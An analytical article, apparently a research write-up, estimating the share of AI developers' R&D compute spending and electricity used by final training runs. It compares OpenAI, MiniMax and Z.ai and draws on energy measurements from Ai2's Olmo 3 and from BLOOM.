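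### From all final runs to the largest one

The 9.6% covers the final runs of every released model, so the largest run's share must be smaller. OpenAI's largest run, for GPT-4.5, cost $390 million, or about four-fifths of the total. That was about 8% of the company's R&D compute spending and 6% of all its compute spending.

These shares are for the whole year, but the run lasted only about a third of it, probably from May to September. If the fleet was near its average size for the year during those months, the run's share of compute spending while it lasted was about three times higher, or 17%. Its share of electricity would be a little higher than its share of spending. If the run's chips drew 90% of their rated power and the rest of the fleet drew 60%, as in the invented example earlier, 6% of the spending would correspond to about 8% of the electricity.

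Several of Epoch AI's inputs could be wrong without anyone outside OpenAI noticing. The table shows the share of research spending that went to final training runs for all released models, recalculated with one input changed at a time.

| Change to Epoch AI's estimate | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Research compute was $1 billion, not $2 billion | 12.0% | 8.3% |
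| Research compute was $3 billion (three-year schedule) | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Chips cost $1.50 an hour | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Chips cost $3.00 an hour | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.5 used 40,000 chips | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4.5 used 100,000 chips | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Epoch AI never learned of GPT-4.5 | 1.8% | 1.3% |

An error in the amortisation guess, in either direction, would leave the R&D share between 8% and 12%. The $2 billion could be too high as well as too low, because part of the 2024 charge may have been for research compute that OpenAI bought in 2023.

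The price per chip-hour matters more, because OpenAI's bill is in dollars rather than chip-hours. The bill reflects the rates OpenAI's suppliers charged, while Epoch AI priced the run at market rates. If OpenAI paid less than the market rate, the estimate overstates the run's share.

The total for "all compute" also leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thinks was probably less than OpenAI spent on its own inference. If Microsoft spent the same amount, $1.8 billion, including it would lower the final runs' share of all compute from 7.1% to 5.6%.

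The last row shows by far the biggest change, and it nearly happened. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Epoch AI's window closed at the end of March. If OpenAI had waited until April, the same method would have attributed less than 2% of R&D compute to final runs, even though the chips would have done the same work. Shelving the model would have had the same effect, and OpenAI could plausibly have done that. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

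The largest run of 2024 could be one that the public never heard of, because the $4.5 billion left after the final runs includes every model that OpenAI trained and abandoned. A secret run twice as expensive as GPT-4.5's would have cost about $780 million, or 16% of R&D compute spending, so the budget alone doesn't rule it out. But it would have needed either a much bigger cluster than GPT-4.5's or most of a year on a similar one, and very few sites could have hosted it in 2024. An abandoned run of about GPT-4.5's size or smaller seems more likely, and would leave the estimate for the largest run roughly unchanged.

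### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in early January 2026, and their listing documents include R&D compute spending. Their totals therefore come from company disclosures, while the total in the OpenAI estimate comes from press reports. Both companies also publish most of their models, so estimates of their spending on final training runs probably miss fewer large runs than the OpenAI estimate does.

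Neither company's figures covered the whole of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the most recent periods they had. As with OpenAI, they matched the spending to models released one quarter later. The dollar figures for final runs are calculated from the shares.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Releases counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
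| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs' cost | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Estimating the numerator takes more steps than it did for GPT-4.5, because there is no cluster to count. Denain and Wu apply the conversion described earlier to Epoch AI's estimates of the number of calculations used to train each model. They assume the chip is the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly. It can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second at the precision they assume for nearly all the models.

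At an MFU of 0.23, the middle of the study's range for pretraining, one chip does about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ useful calculations an hour. A hypothetical run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take 1.2 million chip-hours and cost $2.6 million at $2.12 per chip-hour. The cost would fall to $1.2 million at the favourable ends of both ranges, an MFU of 0.35 and $1.50 per chip-hour, and rise to $5.6 million at the unfavourable ends.

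Denain and Wu used a Monte Carlo simulation to turn these ranges into a range for the share. Each of the 50,000 trials draws a utilisation and a price at random from the assumed distributions, along with a FLOP count for any model whose developer disclosed too little to estimate it precisely, and calculates the resulting share. The median is the middle result, and the 90% confidence interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5% of results.

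In each of the 50,000 rounds, the simulation applies one price and one utilisation to all of a company's models. Denain and Wu reason that these depend more on the market and the period than on the particular model. Using shared values widens the interval. If each model had its own random price, overestimates for some models would often offset underestimates for others, and the total would look more certain than it is.

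#### The Hailuo video models

Much of MiniMax's high share comes from one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to determine the model's training compute precisely. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its training cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They defend the size of the estimate by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

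Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. As Denain and Wu acknowledge, this estimate is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the total for the remaining models would be about $95 million, and their final runs would account for about 18% of it. That assumption is a guess, but the result suggests that the video models explain only part of the gap between MiniMax and the other two companies.

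The figures for MiniMax are also not fully consistent. Denain and Wu say that Hailuo 02's $18 million was about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, which implies a training total of $45 million, or 32% of its R&D compute. The headline share of 22.6% implies a total of $32 million. Medians from a simulation don't generally add up, so there may be no mistake, but a gap of that size is a reason not to rely on the 22.6%.

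If the median is right, Hailuo 02 was probably MiniMax's largest run and took about 13% of its R&D compute. That is a higher share than GPT-4.5 had at OpenAI, but the comparison is weak because the interval of $5 million to $51 million corresponds to a share of 4% to 36%. Denain and Wu don't identify Z.ai's largest run, so their figures show only that it took less than 12.3%.

#### Other weak points

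The $216 million figure for Z.ai's R&D compute spending is probably too low because it covers only fees to outside suppliers. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute from cloud companies, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus doesn't report separately what it spent on its own hardware for R&D. If Z.ai's own machines did a meaningful part of the research, final runs took less than 12.3% of the total. Denain and Wu believe that Z.ai relied mainly on outside suppliers, so the error is probably modest.

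The mismatch between the RL utilisation ranges in the article's text and its appendix could matter more. The middle of the range is 0.10 in the text and about 0.03 in the appendix, so the same RL calculations cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's values. The effect on the totals depends on how much RL the models had. If RL made up 10% of a company's training calculations, switching to the appendix's range would raise the cost of its final runs by about 44%. A share of 12.3% calculated with the text's range would become nearly 18%. The effect on OpenAI's 2024 figure would be smaller, because GPT-4.5 makes up most of the sum and Epoch AI estimated its cost from the cluster and the number of days.

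None of these corrections would make final runs the majority of R&D compute at any of the three companies. To reach a majority, MiniMax's share would have to more than double, and OpenAI's would have to rise fivefold. The finding that most R&D compute goes elsewhere is therefore much more certain than any of the individual percentages. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

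*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* appeared in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter for more informal work. A notice on the Substack version attributes the views to the two authors and not necessarily to Epoch AI.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu asked whether these shares could help show how quickly other companies can catch up with the leaders. A company at the frontier has to run experiments to find out which of many plausible research directions work at scale. A follower can skip some of that work by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on text that the leading model wrote, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to concentrate its effort. If this is right, a follower should spend a larger share of its R&D compute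 on final runs than a leader does, and it could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original development cost.

MiniMax seems to fit. Its share is the highest of the three, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, more than it attributed to either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6% even though it spent only about a twentieth as much on R&D compute. Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which hints that Z.ai has learned from Claude too, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

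Estimates for three companies, with error bars this wide, cannot settle the question. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's interval of 6.4% to 23.5% includes the central estimates for the other two companies. The comparison also mixes different periods and businesses. MiniMax, for example, sells video generation as well as language models. A company that turns more of its research into released products, or publishes nearly everything it trains, will spend a higher share on final runs even if it learns nothing from its rivals.

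The share is an awkward test of the theory because copying can make final runs cheaper as well as experiments. In Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI*, investment analysts attribute the strong performance of Chinese open-weight models (those that anyone can download) to more efficient algorithms and large-scale distillation. A more efficient algorithm cuts the cost of the final run. If a follower halves the cost of both its experiments and its final runs, its total costs fall by half but its share stays the same, so the share would not show that any catching up had happened.

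A better test would compare the total R&D compute that a leader and a follower each needed to reach the same level of capability. MiniMax's $141 million is about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's $5 billion, but MiniMax's models were less capable than OpenAI's, and hardware and techniques had improved by the time MiniMax did most of its spending. A comparison of more companies with equally capable models could still support the theory.

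If the theory holds, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should spend a smaller share of their research budgets on final runs than their followers do, and MiniMax's 22.6% would be a poor guide to their shares. OpenAI's lower share is consistent with this, but that is one company's figure for one year.

### The 2026 filings

Denain and Wu wrote in March that the main obstacle to adding more companies was a lack of reliable data on compute spending. They hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide it. Two of those companies have since published filings, but Epoch AI does not seem to have repeated the study for either. No such study is listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which covers work up to late November 2026, or *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December.

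Finding the share that goes to final training runs requires the cost of those runs and total research spending. Reasonable figures for Anthropic's total are now available for two periods. Based on Anthropic's filing, Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a report in The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which would be about 56% of that year's reported compute bill.

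The numerator, spending on final training runs, is much harder to estimate. With a one-quarter lag, spending in the first half of 2026 corresponds to models released between April and September, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both released in September. The estimate requires the size of each model's final run, which the accounts do not show. Anthropic also uses a mix of chip types, so the estimate could not rely on a single chip speed and hourly price.

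Models that descend from one another are also hard to count. Denain and Wu count the training of a shared base model only once, even if the company releases several versions of it. Applying that rule to Anthropic requires knowing whether Opus 5.5 came from a new pretraining run or from further training of Opus 5. If it was further training, the final run behind Opus 5.5 could be far smaller than the model's importance suggests.

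If Anthropic spent the same share of its $5.93 billion on final runs as the three companies did, 9.6% to 22.6%, those runs would have cost about $570 million to $1.3 billion for the half-year, or 6% to 15% of all its compute spending. There is no particular reason to expect Anthropic to resemble any of them, so the range is most useful as a rough check on other estimates. If a single Anthropic run took 40% of the half-year's compute, for example, its spending pattern would be quite unlike the three on record.

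In a passage of its filing quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), SpaceX says that Grok 5 "is currently being trained" at Colossus II, one of its data centres. The filing does not give the cost of the run. Estimating it the way Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5 would require the number of chips used and the number of days the run took. The number of chips can't be inferred from the size of Colossus II, because Anthropic rents some of the capacity there.

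The only estimate of this kind for a frontier developer is therefore for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI still cited that earlier work in September 2026 when it discussed how R&D compute is divided. By then OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 bill. If a final run still took the same share of all compute as GPT-4.5 did, it would cost nearly $3 billion. But OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-4.5 used a smaller pretraining run, so the largest run does not necessarily grow in proportion to the budget.

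## Electricity measured by workload: pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference

A run's share of the bill can differ from its share of the power, partly because some kinds of work draw more electricity than others. The most detailed public measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models along with their code and training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports how much power Nvidia H100 chips, which can draw up to 700 watts each, used at each stage of developing Ai2's Olmo 3 language models.

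| Stage | Average watts per GPU | Share of the 700 W maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 620–649 | 89–93% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 560–660 | 80–94% |
| Preference tuning (comparing better and worse answers) | 272–361 | 39–52% |
| RL: generating attempts | about 600 (estimate) | 86% |
| RL: updating the model | 130–220 | 19–31% |

These figures cover the GPUs alone, without the rest of the IT equipment.

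### Pretraining

Each step of pretraining has a computation phase and a communication phase. Every GPU first runs its own slice of the data through the model and computes gradients, which show how each weight should change to improve the predictions. The GPUs then exchange and average their gradients, so that every copy of the model receives the same update. No GPU can begin the next step until all of them have finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes single jobs in which more than 100,000 GPUs work in lockstep like this.

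During training, a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it communicates. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes steadier power supplies for training racks, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly. Because all the GPUs pause together, a whole site's demand can swing by tens of megawatts, sometimes more than once a second.

These swings barely affect the average if the pauses are short. Engineers shorten them by letting the GPUs communicate while they calculate, and Morrison and colleagues attribute pretraining's high average to this overlap. The GPUs pause for longer when the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model that lets the run restart after a failure. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Ai2 paper, reports more than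 600 watts per GPU during training and just over 100 watts during checkpoints.

Very large training runs may draw more power than their calculations need. Sudden swings in power draw can damage generators and destabilise the grid, so Choukse and colleagues built software that runs unneeded matrix multiplications on a GPU whenever its activity drops. The software could hold a GPU at up to 100% of its maximum power and slowed the real job by less than 5%. A site using this method would have a nearly flat load close to capacity, but part of that power would do no useful work. Batteries or similar equipment in the racks can smooth the swings with less waste.

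### Reinforcement learning

An RL run has more components. In the kind that Ai2 used, many copies of the model, called generators, write attempts, usually several per problem. A scorer then grades them. For maths or programming, it can be an ordinary program that checks the answer or runs the code. A separate component, the trainer, works out how likely the model was to write each attempt and uses the scores to adjust the weights. The system then copies the new weights to the generators, and the cycle repeats.

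Generating the attempts takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. A model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per attempt. *History Rhymes* (2025) describes runs in which generation took more than 95% of the time when the length limit reached about 32,000 tokens. Attempts also vary in length, so GPUs that finish early wait for the longest one. In one step, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

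*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a study done at Nvidia, compares several ways to arrange the work. The generators and the trainer can take turns on the same GPUs, or they can run on separate groups of GPUs, with each group waiting while the other works. To reduce the waiting, both groups can work at the same time, with the trainer learning from attempts written by a slightly older version of the model. In every arrangement, GPUs draw power while they wait.

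Ai2 overlapped generation and training, but its trainer GPUs still spent about 75% of their time waiting for new attempts. The final RL run for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used 68,500 GPU-hours for generation and 27,400 for training. The trainer GPUs accounted for 29% of the run's GPU-hours but only 12% of its energy. The run averaged about 490 watts per GPU, three-quarters of the average for pretraining the same model.

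The generators' 600 watts is less certain than the other figures. Ai2's energy totals for generation work out to exactly 600 watts per GPU for every model, so Ai2 seems to have assumed that value rather than measured it. The real value could be lower, because generation depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) shows that memory operations use much less power than calculations. If the generators drew 450 watts, the whole RL run would average about 380 watts per GPU, or 59% of pretraining's draw.

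Sharma and colleagues reduced the energy used in RL runs by lowering the clock speed of the H100s. When separate groups of GPUs took turns generating and training, this saved 24% to 28% of the GPUs' energy and lost at most 1.3% of the speed. When generation and training shared the same GPUs, the savings were 5% to 12%. An automatic controller that chose the clock speeds during the run saved up to 17%. The tests used at most 80 GPUs, so the savings may differ at the scale of a frontier developer. A company that adopted the technique could still noticeably cut its largest RL run's share of electricity without moving any chips to other work.

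RL runs are also easier to spread across sites than pretraining runs. In pretraining, the GPUs must exchange gradients at every step, whereas in RL a remote generator only has to receive new weights occasionally and send back text. For a model with 32 billion weights, each update is about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens is well under a megabyte. A trainer that already uses attempts generated with slightly outdated weights can probably also tolerate the delay of a long-distance link. A developer's largest run could therefore occupy parts of several sites, and the power used at any one site would understate the run's total.

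### Experiments

Experiments are numerous, short and uneven. Ai2 launched 813 development runs for the models in its 2025 study, averaging about 840 GPU-hours each. The largest final run used about 400 times as much energy as the average development run. Each job takes some time to start up before training, and the power recordings in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) show two steady levels of power during this phase. Jobs also crash, and chips sit idle until someone launches the next one.

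In Ai2's data for Olmo 3, experiments used only slightly less power per chip than final runs. Development accounted for 82.2% of the GPU-hours and 80.9% of the GPU energy, drawing about 580 watts per GPU compared with about 630 watts for the final runs. Some of that gap comes from RL trainers, which took 467,000 of the development GPU-hours and spent much of their time waiting.

The difference is probably larger at a company whose researchers leave chips unused between jobs, because Ai2's totals appear to count only the hours that jobs used, and idle chips still draw a good deal of power. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) measured the power used by the part of a French public supercomputer that trained BLOOM, an open language model. It drew 200 kilowatts during training. With the servers on but idle, it drew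 91 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, or 46% of the full load.

Power is a poor measure of useful work because chips can draw nearly as much electricity during experiments as in a final run, even if experiments use them as inefficiently as Denain and Wu expect.

### Inference

Inference has a short phase in which the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once and a longer one in which it generates the answer token by token. The first phase keeps the chip's calculating units busy and uses more power. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, power during steady serving swings repeatedly between the levels of the two phases and never falls to idle.

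The power that chips use for inference depends on how many requests they receive. A busy server can process many requests in one batch, while a quiet one sits mostly idle with the model in memory. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as a public service on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 18 days. It received an average of 558 requests an hour and handled them without batching. The GPUs averaged 104 watts each, or 26% of their 400-watt maximum. In ten-minute periods with almost no requests, the machine still used about three-quarters of its average energy.

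In a simulation, Ai2 sent 2,400 chat prompts to one H100 running a small model, first all at once and then at about one per second. The slower test took 27 times as long and used 20 times as much energy, so the chip's average power fell by only about a quarter even though it did far less work per second. Image and video generators can draw more power. The diffusion models in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, which create pictures by gradually removing noise, used nearly the GPU's maximum power unless batches were small.

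None of these tests measured a frontier developer's servers. ChatGPT and Claude have enough users to fill large batches for much of the day, so their chips probably draw far more power than BLOOM's did, at least during those hours. An H100 serving a large language model plausibly averages between about 180 and 600 watts.

### From a share of the bill to a share of the electricity

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s at the same price per chip, so each workload's share of the chips equals its share of the bill. The largest run is a pretraining run on 20,000 chips. The wattages below for pretraining, RL and experiments are rounded from Ai2's measurements, and the inference value is half the chip's maximum power.

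| Workload | Chips (share of the bill) | Watts per GPU | Share of GPU electricity | Share with 500 W of other equipment per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (pretraining) | 20,000 (20%) | 650 | 26% | 23% |
| RL run | 10,000 (10%) | 490 | 10% | 10% |
| Experiments | 30,000 (30%) | 580 | 35% | 33% |
| Inference | 40,000 (40%) | 350 | 28% | 34% |

The largest run's GPUs draw 13 MW (20,000 × 650 W) of the whole fleet's 49.3 MW, or 26%. This calculation assumes that the power of all other equipment is proportional to GPU power, as Ai2 did when it multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment. That can't be quite right, because much of a server keeps running while its GPUs are idle. The last column instead assumes that other equipment draws a constant 500 watts per GPU, which lowers the largest run's share to 23%. The true share is probably between the two.

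The power draw of the inference chips is the least certain input. If they drew 180 watts each, the largest run would take 25% to 31% of the electricity, compared with 21% or 22% at 600 watts. The share also depends on the type of run. If the developer put RL on the 20,000 chips and pretraining on the 10,000, the largest run would still account for 20% of the bill but would use only 20% or 21% of the electricity.

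In Ai2's real data, the largest run's shares of GPU hours and energy are closer together than in the table. That run, which pretrained the larger Olmo 3 model, used 12.6% of the project's H100 hours and about 14% of its energy.

### Projects that disclosed their whole development

Few organisations have published the energy used by a model's failed runs and experiments as well as by its final run. The earliest detailed example is the language model BLOOM, whose final run lasted 118 days on an average of 384 GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues could not meter the whole run, so they multiplied the GPU-hours by the chips' maximum power to get 433 MWh. They then added 257 MWh for idle servers and infrastructure, for a total of about 690 MWh. Multiplying the 200 kilowatts they measured by the length of the run gives only about 570 MWh, probably because a chip's maximum power already includes what it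 draws when idle.

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final run and 63% to intermediate runs, evaluation and similar work. All of this work ran on one supercomputer, so the energy shares should be about the same.

Ai2 has published two such accounts, a 2025 study of a series of models with up to 13 billion active weights and a 2026 study of Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The ratios and the largest run's shares below are calculated from the published figures.

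| Project | Final runs | Development | Development ÷ final runs (energy) | Largest run's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 1.08 million GPU-hours, 433 MWh | 63% of emissions | 1.7 | 37% |
| Ai2's earlier models (2025) | about 0.97 million GPU-hours, 913 MWh | 0.68 million GPU-hours, 459 MWh | 0.5 | 17% |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 1.49 million GPU-hours, 1,947 MWh | 6.85 million GPU-hours, about 8,300 MWh | 4.3 | 14% |

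The megawatt-hours are not comparable between rows, because the Olmo 3 figures cover whole servers and the earlier ones are mostly GPU power. The ratios are more reliable, because each compares work that one team measured the same way.

Development used half as much energy as the final runs in Ai2's 2025 study and more than four times as much as the final runs in its 2026 study. The 2026 study puts development's earlier share at about 50% of total compute, but the 2025 figures imply a third of the energy and about 41% of the GPU-hours. The rise to more than 80% was therefore steeper than Ai2 described.

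Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages in the newer models, each of which has its own settings and data to test. Development accounted for 68.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining hours and more than 91% of the hours at every later stage. Pretraining had the lowest share because its final runs were so large. But the extra stages can't fully explain the rise, because pretraining experiments alone took 2.8 million GPU-hours, about four times as many as all the development work in the 2025 study.

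The Olmo 3 row also excludes the energy used to generate synthetic data, which Ai2 estimates at about 2,030 MWh, slightly more than all the final runs together. Including it lowers the largest run's share of the energy from 14% to 12%. Ai2 generated the data on a different supercomputer with AMD chips, which supplied 37% of the project's total chip-hours but used 17% of its energy. Chip-hours can therefore be a misleading measure of energy use when a fleet mixes hardware.

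### DeepSeek-V3's published cost

Most developers that publish a training cost include only the final run. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer of open models, wrote in the DeepSeek-V3 technical report that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million of those hours and ran on 2,048 GPUs for just under two months.

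DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek also calculated it from an assumed price rather than actual spending. If DeepSeek's ratio of development to final-run hours matched that of Ai2's 2025 models, the total would be about $9.5 million, and if it matched that of Olmo 3, about $31 million. DeepSeek's report does not give the actual ratio, which could lie outside this range.

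V3's total, including the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for everything after pretraining, also excludes the hours spent training one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by distillation from that model. The RL and preference tuning specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours.

### Why open projects may differ from companies

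An open project's final training run can use a larger share of its compute than a frontier company's, partly because open projects serve few users. BLOOM's trial service used 914 kWh in about 18 days, a rate of less than 20 MWh a year, while its final training run used at least 433 MWh. Ai2 did not serve the models in its 2025 study, so it simulated their use. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, inference uses a large part of the electricity that could otherwise go to training.

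Open projects may also explore less because, like other followers, they can build on published methods. BLOOM's organisers had limited time on a public supercomputer and one main model to produce, whereas a large company can pursue several competing designs at once and abandon most of them.

The way the projects count their work also raises the share. A paper about one family of models includes the experiments for that family but may leave out the institute's other research. A company's R&D total covers everything, even staff use of models and research for products that may never be released.

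However, the Olmo 3 results are a reason to doubt that the gap in research spending is large. Olmo 3's final runs took 18% of the GPU-hours, within the range of 10% to 23% that Denain and Wu estimated from accounts for three companies. Morrison and colleagues see this as independent support for the company estimates. It is useful because Ai2 measured its own hours, but it comes from only one project, and the two studies differ in what they count as research.

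The lack of users matters more for the share of all electricity. Suppose a company did research in the same proportions as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 but, like OpenAI in 2025, used only about half of its compute for research. If inference chips drew as much power as research chips, its largest run would use about 7% of its electricity over the period, rather than 14%. With BLOOM's proportions the figure would be about 18%, but none of the three frontier companies whose accounts Denain and Wu studied spent so little on experiments.

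## Fleet power compared with the power of the largest run

Ai2 could add up the electricity for its own project because it ran every job itself. An outsider studying a frontier company has to estimate the largest run's power from the chips it used and divide that by the power of the company's whole fleet, and the two numbers usually come from different sources. Enough is public to try this for three runs: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and a model Meta never released.

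### How much power each developer has

OpenAI ended 2023 with 0.2 GW of capacity. A year later it had 0.6 GW, and by the close of 2025 it had 1.9 GW. These figures come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief financial officer, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* describes the 2025 figure as a projection. OpenAI rounded them to the nearest 0.1 GW, which matters most for the early years, since 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart, but their heights matched the rounded labels, so this added no precision.

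The usual figure for Anthropic, about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in how the two companies compared, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana gives some independent support for the figure. It held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which comes to about 610 MW at Epoch AI's estimate of 871 watts of IT power per chip. Almost all of that was probably for Anthropic. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and Google TPUs elsewhere, so a total of well over 1 GW is believable.

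Google and Meta do not publish power figures for their AI labs. Epoch AI estimates their fleets in H100-equivalents. These convert to power at about 1,000 per megawatt for Google's TPUs and 945 for a typical mix of Nvidia chips. The conversion below treats Meta's AMD chips as if they were Nvidia's.

| Developer | Fleet power at the end of 2025 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | OpenAI's own post, with 2025 as an estimate |
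| Google DeepMind | about 1.6 GW (1.0–2.5) | Epoch AI's chip estimate, converted to power |
| Anthropic | about 1.4 GW (1.0–1.9) | OpenAI's memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1.1 GW (0.6–1.7) | Epoch AI's chip estimate, converted to power |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.7 GW | Chip counts for its two main sites, plus a guess for rented chips |

SpaceX's filings provide a check on the last row. Heffernan takes a nameplate figure of 0.4 GW for 30 June 2025 from the company's quarterly report, and Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* gives 0.6 GW for 30 September. Epoch AI's chip counts and wattages give 0.35 GW and 0.58 GW of IT power for the same dates, if the first chips at the Colossus 2 site were in place by the end of September. Adding 20% for cooling and losses would raise these to 0.42 GW and 0.70 GW, so SpaceX's figures were probably for IT power, at least in 2025.

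SpaceX is the only one of the five with a disclosed figure for 2026. Its nameplate capacity was 1.0 GW in March, 1.4 GW in June and 1.7 GW in September. The company expects about 3 GW at the end of the year, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). These totals include the chips that SpaceX rents to other companies, such as all of Colossus 1 (about 0.35 GW), which went to Anthropic in May.

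The 2026 fleet power of OpenAI and Anthropic can only be estimated roughly, from their spending. OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its fleet averaged about 1.1 GW if it grew at a steady rate. That is $14.5 billion per gigawatt per year. At the same price, the $50 billion that OpenAI committed for 2026 would pay for an average of 3.5 GW, which would mean steady growth from 1.9 GW to about 5.7 GW over the year. Epoch AI mentions third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. But it also noted in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. If OpenAI paid that much more throughout 2026, its fleet would reach only about 3.6 GW by the end of the year.

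### Turning gigawatts into chips

To convert OpenAI's gigawatts into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia sold that year, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Its model divides the added power between chip types, then divides each type's share by the IT power one chip needs. That is about 930 watts for an A100 (the generation before the H100), 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200. The model then weights the resulting chip counts by speed.

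The number of H100-equivalents a fleet gets from a given amount of power depends heavily on its mix of chips. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, which would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents if every new chip had been an H100 and nearly 1.6 million if every one had been a GB200. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, including older chips, is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

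Calculating the share in terms of power avoids most of this uncertainty. OpenAI has given the fleet in gigawatts, so only the training run needs converting, from a number of H100s to megawatts. The right figure for this is 1,453 watts of IT power per H100. Epoch AI's estimates of whole-site power for the industry multiply a chip's rated power by 2.5, which gives 1,750 watts for an H100 and would inflate the share by a fifth.

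It remains uncertain whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW is IT power alone or also includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI thinks it is IT power, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because the alternative implies surprisingly few chips. If the 1.9 GW included cooling and losses, OpenAI's fleet would have been just over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Converting its reported cloud spending into chips gives 1.64 million, which fits the IT-power interpretation much better.

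### GPT-4.5

At 1,453 watts each, the 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster needed between 58 and 145 MW.

OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it reached about 350 MW by mid-year and averaged about 364 MW for the year. Running at full capacity all year, it would have used about 3,200 GWh. In the table below, the middle column uses geometric means of Epoch AI's low and high values, as in the cost estimate for the same run.

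| GPT-4.5's final run | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| IT power | 58 MW | 92 MW | 145 MW |
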